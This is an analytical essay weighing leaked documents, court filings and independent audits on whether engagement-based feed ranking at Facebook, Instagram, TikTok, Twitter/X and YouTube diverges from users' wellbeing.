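In early tests, reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook removed it for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, then asked Zuckerberg about extending the change to other content. She wrote to colleagues in April that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

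This condition is strange when MSI itself is the problem. Posts that set off long chains of comments and reshares generate a lot of MSI, so almost any effective fix would reduce it, and the company was using the proxy to judge whether to correct the proxy. In Zuckerberg's defence, MSI was supposed to represent users' well-being, and anyone who still believed it did would have seen a fall in MSI as a loss for users. But by then the company's own researchers had spent more than a year producing reasons to doubt that MSI represented well-being.

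The fix also worked badly in some of the places that needed it most, because it applied only to civic and health posts. Facebook's software for recognizing civic posts missed many of them in what the company called at-risk countries. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked plan for a one-month test in most of those countries, therefore proposed removing downstream MSI from all content there. Staff planned to judge the test by its effect on misinformation and inflammatory posts, and also on "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

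In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Facebook had moved in the direction Stepanov's team wanted, but more than a year later and only for one subject. Reducing a whole category of content also has a drawback. News became less visible on Facebook in the following years, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) raises the worry that people who see less news are easier to misinform.

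### The angry emoji

*Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses the leaked documents to reconstruct the separate history of the weights on emoji reactions. Facebook had added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" to the like button, and from 2017 the ranking counted each as five likes. Facebook reasoned that a reaction takes slightly more effort than a like and so indicates a stronger response. It also tended to put high weights on new features that it wanted people to adopt.

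According to Nieman Lab (2021), a Facebook employee asked early on whether the ranking change would give the feed a higher ratio of "controversial than agreeable content", and worried that it would let in spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague answered, "It's possible."

In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on political misinformation, toxic political posts, low-quality news and anti-vaccine content. Employees proposed lower weights for some reactions, but at the last minute the company decided against applying them worldwide. Some staff opposed the change, arguing that anger is a core human emotion and that protests against corrupt governments may depend on it. Vendrov and Nixon had raised a similar concern about a feed that filters out anger.

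The weights, measured in likes, came down in stages.

| | Love and sad | Haha and wow | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Public relations played some part in the final weight for anger. According to a July 2020 document that Metz quotes, staff had consulted the communications department about whether 0 or 0.5 was more "externally defendable". Once the weight was zero, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

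Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline made it sound as if Facebook had singled out anger, when all five reactions had the same weight. (The article also wrongly says that Facebook lowered only the angry reaction's weight in 2018.) Click counts support the objection. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "like" 63 billion times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times. At five points each, the loves would be worth 55 billion points and the angry reactions about 2 billion, so the high weight did far more in total for posts that people loved than for posts that made them angry.

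Facebook didn't set out to reward anger in particular, as Techdirt points out. But the feed ranks individual posts, and 200 angry reactions to a false story counted as much as 1,000 likes, even if people clicked the button because they disapproved of the story. Zuckerberg had once publicly encouraged users to express dislike with the angry reaction.

The click counts also explain why the fix reduced activity so little. Angry reactions made up about 0.6% of all likes, loves and angry reactions, so ignoring them was unlikely to have much effect. The result supports the correction claim, but only for a small part of the formula. Changing the weight on comments could reduce activity much more. Facebook also stopped counting deleted and single-character comments at about the same time, which may account for some of the improvement.

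### Posts that users called bad for the world

Another experiment in 2020 did have a drawback. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. A team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down the feed.

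In the first version, people saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. In a summary that the reporters saw, the team wrote that the results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts more gently. People saw more objectionable content than in the first version, but visits and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved that version. A Facebook spokesman replied that the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

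This is the best evidence in these documents for the divergence claim, because Facebook had an alternative ranking and found it did better by a standard users had supplied. But that standard measures what users think is good for society, not their own welfare. The drop in visits is also ambiguous. Users may have missed something they valued, or they may have been like the party guest in Kleinberg's model, who hoped somebody would take the chips away. Roose and colleagues don't give the size of the drop, so the loss of visits that Facebook refused to accept could have been large or trivial.

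Demotion could also fail when a post's score was very high. Facebook often halved the score of a post that it considered bad. The average post scored a few hundred, Merrill and Oremus write, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts were getting as much as a billion. A post with a score that high would stay at the top of the feed even after Facebook halved it.

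Managers feared accusations of political bias as well as lost engagement. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) quotes an internal post from August 2019 about a plan to favour high-quality news. The company had decided not to reduce low-quality news because it feared being accused of anti-conservative bias. Roose and colleagues heard a similar account of a tool for demoting posts that provoke hateful comments, though Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, disputed it. A company can therefore reject a correction that would benefit users and barely reduce engagement because of who would lose reach.

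### What the leaked memos can prove

Facebook objected strongly to the coverage. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, complained of "deliberate mischaracterizations", and The Markup reports that the company also accused the Journal of "cherry-picking". Facebook answered the broader charge that it divides society in an internal memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. The company argued that polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media existed, that it has fallen in some countries where social media use is high, and that misinformation also spreads on messaging apps that don't rank content.

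These are good reasons to doubt that Facebook's ranking is the main cause of political division. But the researchers who criticized MSI claimed only that the formula favoured worse posts, and Facebook partly conceded this. In the same memo, it accepted that after the change people were more likely to come across posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views.

The charge of cherry-picking is harder to answer. Haugen had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, which looked for harm, and she chose which documents to take. Journalists then chose among those. In Slate's *Academic Researchers Need Access to the Facebook Papers* (2021), researchers at New York University pointed out that most of the documents released by then seemed to be slide summaries and staff discussions, and they asked whether full research designs and statistics existed. According to The Journalist's Resource, the public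 has been able to search more than 800 documents since October 2023. Outsiders can therefore check the journalists' choices but not Haugen's.

Two documents about switching ranking off show how misleading a selection of documents could be. In a presentation from May 2018, an employee described the evidence in favour of ranking as "extensive, and nearly universal" and wrote that usage drops immediately without it. The other document reports an experiment in which users with a chronological feed saw more posts and advertising revenue rose. The researcher guessed that these users were scrolling in frustration. A journalist with only one of the documents could have written either that ranking supports Facebook's business or that Facebook would earn more without it, depending on which one they had.

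The memos are good evidence of what the weights were, what staff told managers and what the managers decided. Employees writing to colleagues had little obvious reason to invent faults in their own product. The memos are much weaker evidence about the size of any effect, because the published accounts usually give a direction, such as "less misinformation", without a number. The severity claim is therefore untested. The user-change claim has little support beyond an employee's comment that their mother had become polarized.

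Facebook may have come close to testing the turning-point claim. A spokeswoman told Metz that the company ran three tests of the MSI weights at various strengths before the launch. If it had also asked the users in each test how good their feeds were, it would have known whether weaker MSI weights were better for them than stronger ones.

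## Company research on wellbeing disclosed by leaks and courts

Haugen's documents also included research on how people feel when they use the company's apps. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman) quoted a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook, which owns Instagram and renamed itself Meta the following month, replied that the Journal had misread the research.

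### What the Instagram surveys asked

The figure came from a survey in which teenagers reported whether they had recently struggled with any of twelve problems, such as loneliness, anxiety or body image. Those who had struggled with a problem then chose whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or made no difference. About 32% of the girls with body-image problems chose "worse". In a hypothetical group of 100 girls, 40 of whom had body-image problems, about 13 of the 100 would have said Instagram made those problems worse.

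Pratiti Raychoudhury, Facebook's head of research, pointed out in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) that for eleven of the twelve problems studied, more of the affected girls thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. She also objected that some of the research involved only 40 teenagers and that none of it measured cause and effect.

The objection about cause and effect is right, because a girl who feels bad about her body can't know how she would have felt without the app. But the objection applies equally to the eleven favourable answers.

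The survey also asked about Instagram as a whole, including friends' photos and comments that would appear under any ranking. A later Meta study provided more direct evidence about the ranking. During the 2023–24 school year, researchers asked more than 1,100 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then examined what the app had shown them. Jeff Horwitz reported in October 2025 that posts resembling eating-disorder content made up about 10% of what the app showed the teenagers who felt bad most often and about 3% of what it showed the others.

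The posts may have made these teenagers unhappy, or unhappy teenagers may have lingered on such posts and so received more of them. In the second case, the feed would be giving the most of this material to the people it is most likely to hurt. That fits the divergence claim, but nobody tested whether a different ranking would have made these teenagers feel better.

### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, an experiment on cause and effect in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (measuring oneself against others), according to Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025), which drew on a court filing by US school districts that are suing Meta. In the first version of the story, participants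 also gave up Instagram, but the text printed a day later in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) mentions only Facebook.

The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed.

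The worry about news coverage is reasonable because people who give up Facebook know they have done so, whereas patients in a drug trial don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. A participant who has read for years that Facebook is bad for people might expect to feel better after a week away, and report feeling better for that reason. Researchers can partly check for this by asking participants beforehand what they expect, then looking at those who expected no change. A flaw like this is a reason to run a better study, so it doesn't explain very well why Meta would give up on the question.

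Some staff thought the results were sound. "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison," one researcher wrote, although the remark covers only one of the four findings. Another worried that keeping quiet would resemble tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Neither account gives the number of participants or the size of the improvement, so Project Mercury is weaker evidence than the deactivation trials that academics have since published in full.

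Even a flawless version of the study would have revealed little about ranking, because someone who leaves Facebook for a week escapes notifications, group arguments and photos of other people's holidays as well as the ranked feed. Notifications alone matter quite a lot. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), which compares court documents with the companies' public reports, describes an internal presentation showing that notifications triggered 33% of teenagers' Instagram sessions between midnight and 4 a.m.

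### TikTok's holdout group

TikTok ran a much larger experiment that changed only the ranking. In December 2021 it announced that it was testing ways to break up runs of videos on subjects such as extreme dieting and loneliness, because watching many of them in a row could be a problem. By early 2022 it had given the new version to 90% of its US users and kept the other 10%, about 15 million people, on the old one as a holdout group.

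The public learned of the holdout group in August 2026, when Olivia Carville reported for Bloomberg on a confidential TikTok document from March 2023. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) quotes the document's explanation that TikTok had struck "a delicate balance" between keeping users safe and being able to measure how the change affected the number of people using the app each day.

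TikTok staff wrote the document after Carville's magazine asked about a 16-year-old New Yorker who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok had randomly put his account in the holdout group less than a month earlier. According to Carville's feature, reprinted in *The Headline Shook Me* on No One Planned This, the staff reviewed 7,563 videos that TikTok had served him in his last two weeks. About 73% had themes such as mental-health struggles or heartbreak but didn't break TikTok's rules, and almost 10% did break them. The staff recommended shrinking the holdout group to under 1% of users and keeping each person in it for seven days instead of six months or a year.

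One case can't show that the ranking caused a death, and nobody knows what he would have seen on the new version. But the review shows why deleting forbidden videos wouldn't have been enough. Most of these videos were acceptable individually, and the danger TikTok had identified came from repetition. A system that scores each video separately by predicted engagement doesn't penalize repetition, so it can keep recommending sad videos as long as the user keeps watching.

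TikTok told Bloomberg that the test was a routine check of whether safety changes were working, and that it has since refined how it runs such tests. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) reports that TikTok, in New York State's lawsuit against it, denied that such tests make the app less safe for people left on the old version. Companies usually defend control groups by saying they don't yet know whether a change works, but that defence is weaker for a group of 15 million people that included children and lasted for months. A former TikTok safety worker told Carville that the group was much too large and should have excluded minors.

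The experiment's design was better for testing the divergence claim than anything an outside researcher could arrange. TikTok assigned users at random, changed only the ranking, and kept the groups apart for up to a year. A survey asking a few thousand people in each group how they felt would have shown whether the original ranking was worse for users than an available alternative. If TikTok ran such a survey, the results are not public. In August 2026, U.S. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the company asking for the experiment's full results and every metric used.

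It is therefore also unknown whether the safer feed reduced engagement on TikTok. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* asks whether the company would have withdrawn the change if engagement had fallen. TikTok probably expected to keep the change, since companies with serious doubts about a change don't usually start by giving it to 90% of their users.

### The fake reset button

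In 2023 TikTok was running another experiment on ranking, a test of "Algo Refresh", a tool that clears a user's recommendations and starts again. New York alleges that thousands of people who tried to use tools like this one, including children, received versions that did nothing (Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*).

The placebo design solves the problem that Project Mercury ran into. Everyone who presses the button believes that the feed has changed, so any difference between the groups must come from the recommendations. But it is an awful way to treat people who may be trying to escape harmful videos. A product manager on TikTok's wellbeing team objected at the time that the tool was meant to give users control and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that", as Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety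 Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026) reports.

New York claims that TikTok ran the test to measure time spent on the app and advertising revenue. TikTok says the lawsuit misrepresents its practices. If New York is right, the test gave TikTok a way to separate the effect of ranking from the effect of expectations.

### Twelve minutes a day

TikTok's documents also contain an unusually exact figure for how much usage the company would give up. Chapman and Steinberg quote its head of research and development as willing to "accept a 5% drop in stay time" from tools that help minors and excessive users limit their use. The heaviest-using 10% of 13- to 17-year-olds spent at least 242 minutes a day on TikTok, so a 5% drop for someone at that threshold would be about 12 minutes. In tests, the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends.

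This is relevant to the correction claim because TikTok would accept a small loss of engagement. An employee warned that even a small loss could reduce revenue, because the affected users see advertisements. However, the limit applied to screen-time tools, and TikTok might have accepted a larger or smaller loss from a change in ranking.

One of the tools was a video suggesting that the user take a break. Kleinberg and colleagues had proposed such breaks as a test for impulsive watching. Chapman and Steinberg cite an internal study in which 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the video. These users may have wanted to keep watching, or they may have skipped the video on impulse. TikTok's own researchers thought it was too easy to skip, and a break can only test for impulsive watching if it gives users enough time to reflect.

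### The trials of 2026

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta's Instagram and Google's YouTube negligent for targeting children with addictive features, and awarded $6 million to a plaintiff who was 17 when she sued. Both companies said they would appeal. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled just before the trial. Also in March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about child safety. In August four state attorneys general were trying another case against Meta (Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*). By early October Meta had settled with nearly every state, agreeing to change its platforms and pay up to $18 billion. According to Claims Journal, $5.3 billion of that depends on whether TikTok and Snap make similar changes and comparable payments. TikTok agreed in September to pay Alabama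 up to $300 million, but New York's case against the company was still pending in October.

None of these outcomes measures how far engagement diverges from users' welfare. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether two companies had been careless and had harmed one young woman. It didn't have to compare her feed with one ranked differently, separate the effects of ranking from those of autoplay and endless scrolling, or consider the average user. A product can seriously injure a few people even if most enjoy it. It can also make a billion people slightly worse off without giving any of them a case worth taking to court. Settlements are even less informative, since a company may pay to avoid a trial it expects to win.

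### Who chooses the evidence

Before the Los Angeles trial, the four companies being sued handed over more than six million documents, but the public has seen only the few that the plaintiffs' lawyers found useful. If a company ran 200 studies of features that have no effect on wellbeing, about five would show harm by chance and about five would show a benefit, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The plaintiffs' lawyers would publish the studies that showed harm, and the company would publish those that showed a benefit.

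Lawyers also summarize the documents they select. The school districts allege that Meta recognized that optimizing for teenagers' engagement led it to show them more harmful content, but did so anyway. This allegation bears more directly on ranking than anything else in the filing, and it would be strong evidence for the divergence claim if the underlying study supports it. But the documents behind it weren't public when Reuters reported it, and Stone said the plaintiffs were relying on "cherry-picked quotes". Chapman and Steinberg concluded in February 2026 that the released documents had so far revealed little about TikTok's recommender.

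Figures can also become inaccurate as they pass from a company slide to an expert witness and then to a summary. Chapman and Steinberg write that about 13% of TikTok's US users under 18, or nearly nine million, spend more than three and a half hours a day on the app. That implies about 69 million such users in a country with roughly 73 million children, including babies. They also write that 10 million people, presumably US minors, spend over six hours a day on it, a group TikTok described as its top 1%. TikTok had a billion users worldwide in 2021, and 1% of that is 10 million, so the figure probably covers users of all ages worldwide.

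Leaks and court cases can only disclose research that companies chose to do. Companies measure engagement in nearly every test, but they measure wellbeing only if somebody proposes it and a manager agrees. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, recently unredacted documents show that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study its effects on teenagers' health. If companies turn down such studies or stop them early, a shortage of internal evidence of harm is little reason to think there is no harm.

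Companies also choose what to publish. European law requires large platforms to assess their own risks, and TikTok stated in its 2025 assessment that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords. Chapman and Steinberg point out that nobody can tell from this number whether the filters work.

Disclosure may discourage research, because a company that never studies whether its feed makes people unhappy has no such study to hand over. Reuters noted that the school districts' allegations against Meta are more detailed than those against the other companies. Meta may have behaved worse, or it may have studied its users more and left more for lawyers to find.

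Blackburn and Blumenthal also asked TikTok to identify every US experiment since January 2019 in which it had withheld a protection from a control group. A complete list with results would prevent either side from selecting only the studies that support its case, but it couldn't include experiments that TikTok chose not to run.

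## Audits that compare ranked feeds with what users say they want

Outside researchers can audit a company's feeds, even though they can't rerun its experiments. They record what a recommender system selects and compare it with an alternative, such as a chronological feed from the same account. If they also ask users which posts they wanted, they can test the divergence claim without relying on documents that a company or a lawyer chose.

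### Ten tweets from each feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) ran such an audit of Twitter in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They recruited 806 American users through a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant installed a browser extension that hid the page while it copied the first ten tweets of their ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed.

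Participants then rated the roughly twenty tweets from both feeds, mixed in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author was, and reported how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also rated its leaning, whether the author was hostile to the other side, and how it affected their own opinion of each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like each tweet on Twitter, answering yes, no or indifferent.

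The results below are in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much ratings varied within the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small difference and 0.5 SD a medium one.

| Participants' rating | Ranked feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
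| Hostility to the other side (out-group animosity) | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting tweets like this one | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting tweets like this one, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Readers felt happier with the ranked feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would make readers happier and less angry, because Twitter tested whether its rankings brought people back.

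*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which reuses the same data, describes a common objection to audits, that a ranking may only reflect tastes it has learned from its users. This could explain the anger, since a system that serves its users well would show more angry tweets to people who enjoy them. The question about wanting similar tweets helps to test this explanation, and the answers were mixed. If participants had split evenly between "yes", "indifferent" and "no", the overall gain of 0.06 SD would mean about one tweet in twenty moving from "indifferent" to "yes", and the loss on political tweets would mean about one in seven moving from "yes" to "indifferent".

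So when the target is users' stated preference and the alternative is a chronological feed, the divergence claim is true of political tweets but narrowly false of the feed as a whole. Presumably the ranked feed's better selection of other tweets outweighed its worse selection of political ones. Even on politics and current affairs, the ranked feed did better by at least one measure. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) compared the news in the same two kinds of feed and found that the ranked feed had less news, but of higher quality.

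Participants' politics could have distorted their ratings of authors, so Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the tweets, and its labels showed a similar pattern. The sample is a bigger worry because participants were younger and more often Democrats than the Twitter users in a national election survey. About 53% were under 35, compared with 33% in the survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%.

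### A feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed was bound to beat the other two on stated preference because it used the answers themselves, which a real platform would have to predict. The other ways in which the feed changed are more informative.

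Tweets in the new feed expressed more happiness, less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between political sides than those in Twitter's ranking. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

Suppose a Democrat's twenty tweets include three Republican attacks on Democrats and three Democratic attacks on Republicans. The Democrat says they don't want to see the first three but do want to see the rest. A feed ranked by those answers then has half as many attacks, all aimed at Republicans. Such a feed is more pleasant to read but unlikely to make anyone think better of Republicans. In the audit, ranking by stated preference did not differ significantly from Twitter's own ranking in its effect on how readers felt about the two sides.

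People seem to dislike insults to their own side much more than insults to their opponents, and they stand by that preference when asked. They don't stand by every kind of group loyalty, though. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook by Agan and others, who defined groups by race or religion. In that research, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Many people endorse favouring their own party, but they may favour their own race out of a habit they would rather not have.

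When tweets tied on stated preference, Milli and colleagues tried choosing the less hostile one instead of picking at random. This greatly reduced hostility to the other side in the feed without showing readers more tweets from their own side. Because the change affected only ties, it didn't lower the feed's score on stated preference. A company might therefore be able to benefit society without making its feed worse for users, at least by this measure, although the audit couldn't show what the company would lose.

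These results all come from re-sorting about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. Some Democrats might be glad to read polite tweets from Republicans, but the pool may have contained few of them.

### Personal values and replies on X

Users may approve of a post that doesn't reflect anything they care about deeply, so Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) started with people's values in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, they surveyed 715 American X users about 19 basic values, including caring, tradition and hedonism, from a list developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A browser extension collected each person's ranked and chronological feeds, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

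The researchers then took posts from accounts that people followed and worked out which values made a post more likely to appear in the ranked feed. Posts about obeying rules, keeping society secure and preserving tradition were more likely to appear than posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature.

They compared these results with people's own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Users' values correlated at 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.150 with the values that the ranking favoured. People had chosen accounts that matched their values fairly well, but X tended to favour the posts from those accounts that matched them less.

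| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking favoured | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values users thought it favoured | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

In a second study by the same team, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037). Both groups thought the ranking matched their values better than it did, so users may not be very good at noticing this mismatch.

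Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the pattern. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. X gave predicted replies a large weight, so a Democrat who argues with conservative posts would see more of them and have more to argue with. The same process would promote the seat post from the 2023 example.

There is little direct evidence for this. Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded actions, and Epstein and colleagues had value labels for 961 actions by 149 people. If the percentage refers to those 961 actions, the finding about replies is based on about 65 replies. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested the mechanism causally.

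The party difference may also have a simpler explanation. The study appears to compare everybody's values with a single set of figures for what the ranking favours. If so, the ranking could match Democrats' values less well even if X treated every user identically, because it favours tradition and conformity, which Republicans tend to rate more highly. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) supports this explanation in one respect. It found that a ranking boosted right-leaning content for users on both sides, while left-leaning content got no boost even among left-leaning users. But the ranking also increased toxic content by 80.3% for left-leaning users and had no significant effect on it for right-leaning users, which fits better with a system that has learned what each group will argue with. Both explanations may be partly right.

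According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait (posts meant to provoke anger), and that the company had known this. X had recently given much more weight to replies to friends' posts, apparently through the mutual-follow bonus in the August code, and Bier said this reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. This would be better evidence for the role of replies than anything in the study, and would also support the correction claim. But Bier didn't explain in the post how X measured ragebait or what happened to engagement.

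A mismatch with someone's values also doesn't prove that they didn't want the post. A person who puts caring first and tradition near the bottom may still want to read about a local church closing. When Milli and colleagues asked people about actual tweets, people slightly preferred the ranked feed. The negative correlation is therefore weaker evidence for the divergence claim than it appears.

### The YouTube rabbit hole

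The most famous charge against a recommender system is that YouTube leads ordinary viewers to extremism. In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suggested that YouTube recommends increasingly extreme videos to keep people watching. The idea spread further in 2019, when the journalist Kevin Roose traced one man's drift into the alt-right, a far-right movement that includes many white nationalists. People began to call this path a rabbit hole.

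An early audit, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019) by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and others, found that many people who commented on milder contrarian channels later commented on more extreme ones. It also found that viewers could reach alt-right channels through recommendations that weren't personalized. However, comments don't show how people found a channel, and few viewers may actually follow those recommendations to alt-right channels.

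In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) studied personalized recommendations using 100,000 scripted accounts, each trained on 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum. Each account then followed the "up next" recommendation about twenty times. The first video on the homepage matched the account's politics 58% of the time for very left-wing accounts and 65.5% of the time for very right-wing ones. But the videos barely became more extreme as the accounts followed the recommendations. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), they moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the left-wing accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the right-wing ones.

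The share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had classed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. About 36% of the accounts received at least one. Even a low rate can produce a figure that high, since a 2% chance at each of twenty steps would give about a third of accounts at least one such recommendation.

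These accounts always watched whatever came next, so they could not show what people choose to watch. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded the recommendations shown to 1,181 Americans and the videos they watched in the second half of 2020. Only 6.1% watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants, about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. Viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. Among participants who did not already subscribe to such channels, 3% followed a recommendation to an extremist channel or to one in a milder "alternative" category.

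This share is small, but it could represent many people because YouTube has over 250 million users in the United States. YouTube also kept recommending extremist videos to people who were already interested in them. When a participant was watching an extremist video, 41.1% of the recommendations beside it led to other extremist videos.

It's hard to know whether the recommendations made things worse for those viewers, because they might have found similar videos anyway. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of recommendations from that of viewers' own choices. They chose 125 real viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube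 had the same information about all of them. One bot then continued with the videos the real person had watched next. The other three followed recommendations, one choosing the top video in the sidebar, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the real person. The gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers and small for people in the centre. In another test, bots switched from far-right to moderate videos, and within about 30 videos the sidebar had almost stopped recommending far-right ones. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after the bots had watched 90 moderate ones.

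This is good evidence that recommendations weren't pulling heavy viewers further right than their own choices did. But those viewers had been using YouTube for years, and earlier recommendations may have influenced their choices. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the panel covered only desktop computers.

The trails of recommendations that bots followed and the records of what people watched can both be accurate. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) shows how, using a simulation of 600 users and 600 videos in which the recommender suggested videos that similar users had watched. When simulated users started with one far-right video and then picked recommendations at random, the far-right share of their recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in twenty steps. When users picked according to their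 tastes, they watched no more extreme content than they would have chosen from the whole catalogue without a recommender.

A bot that clicks on anything will eventually click on something obscure, and the system will then match the bot with the few people who love that subject. Most real viewers skip the obscure video, and the system learns to stop suggesting it. The mechanism doesn't depend on politics, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that it would work the same way for Japanese carpentry. The simulation is very simple and proves only that the two kinds of result are compatible, but it does suggest that following a bot's recommendations is a poor way to estimate how many people reach the same videos.

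The same caution applies to some newer audits. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) ran 180 sessions a day on YouTube's French news section before the 2022 presidential election. Each session started in a browser with no history and let autoplay choose four more videos. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) examined TikTok.

The popular version of the rabbit hole story is probably wrong for YouTube since 2019, but the earlier years are less clear. YouTube changed its system in 2019 and later reported that people spent 50% less time watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" that it recommended. If that figure is right, the old system had recommended a fair amount of such material to people who then watched it. Nobody outside the company can check this now, because the old system no longer exists.

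### The limits of a single comparison

Most of these audits examine one version of a ranking over a short period, so they can't test the turning-point claim. Even so, Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), which announced Epstein's results, said that the feed drifts further from what people care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour. That may be true, but the study didn't compare weaker and stronger versions of the algorithm, and a cruder ranking might have matched people's values even less well.

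The audits also show little about lasting effects. Milli's participants gave their opinion of the other side immediately after reading each tweet, and the change in opinion could have faded within hours or grown over a year of daily use. Researchers can learn more by assigning people to different feeds for weeks, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

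None of these audits measured whether people were better off, since neither the anger in a feed nor the number of extremist videos measures welfare.

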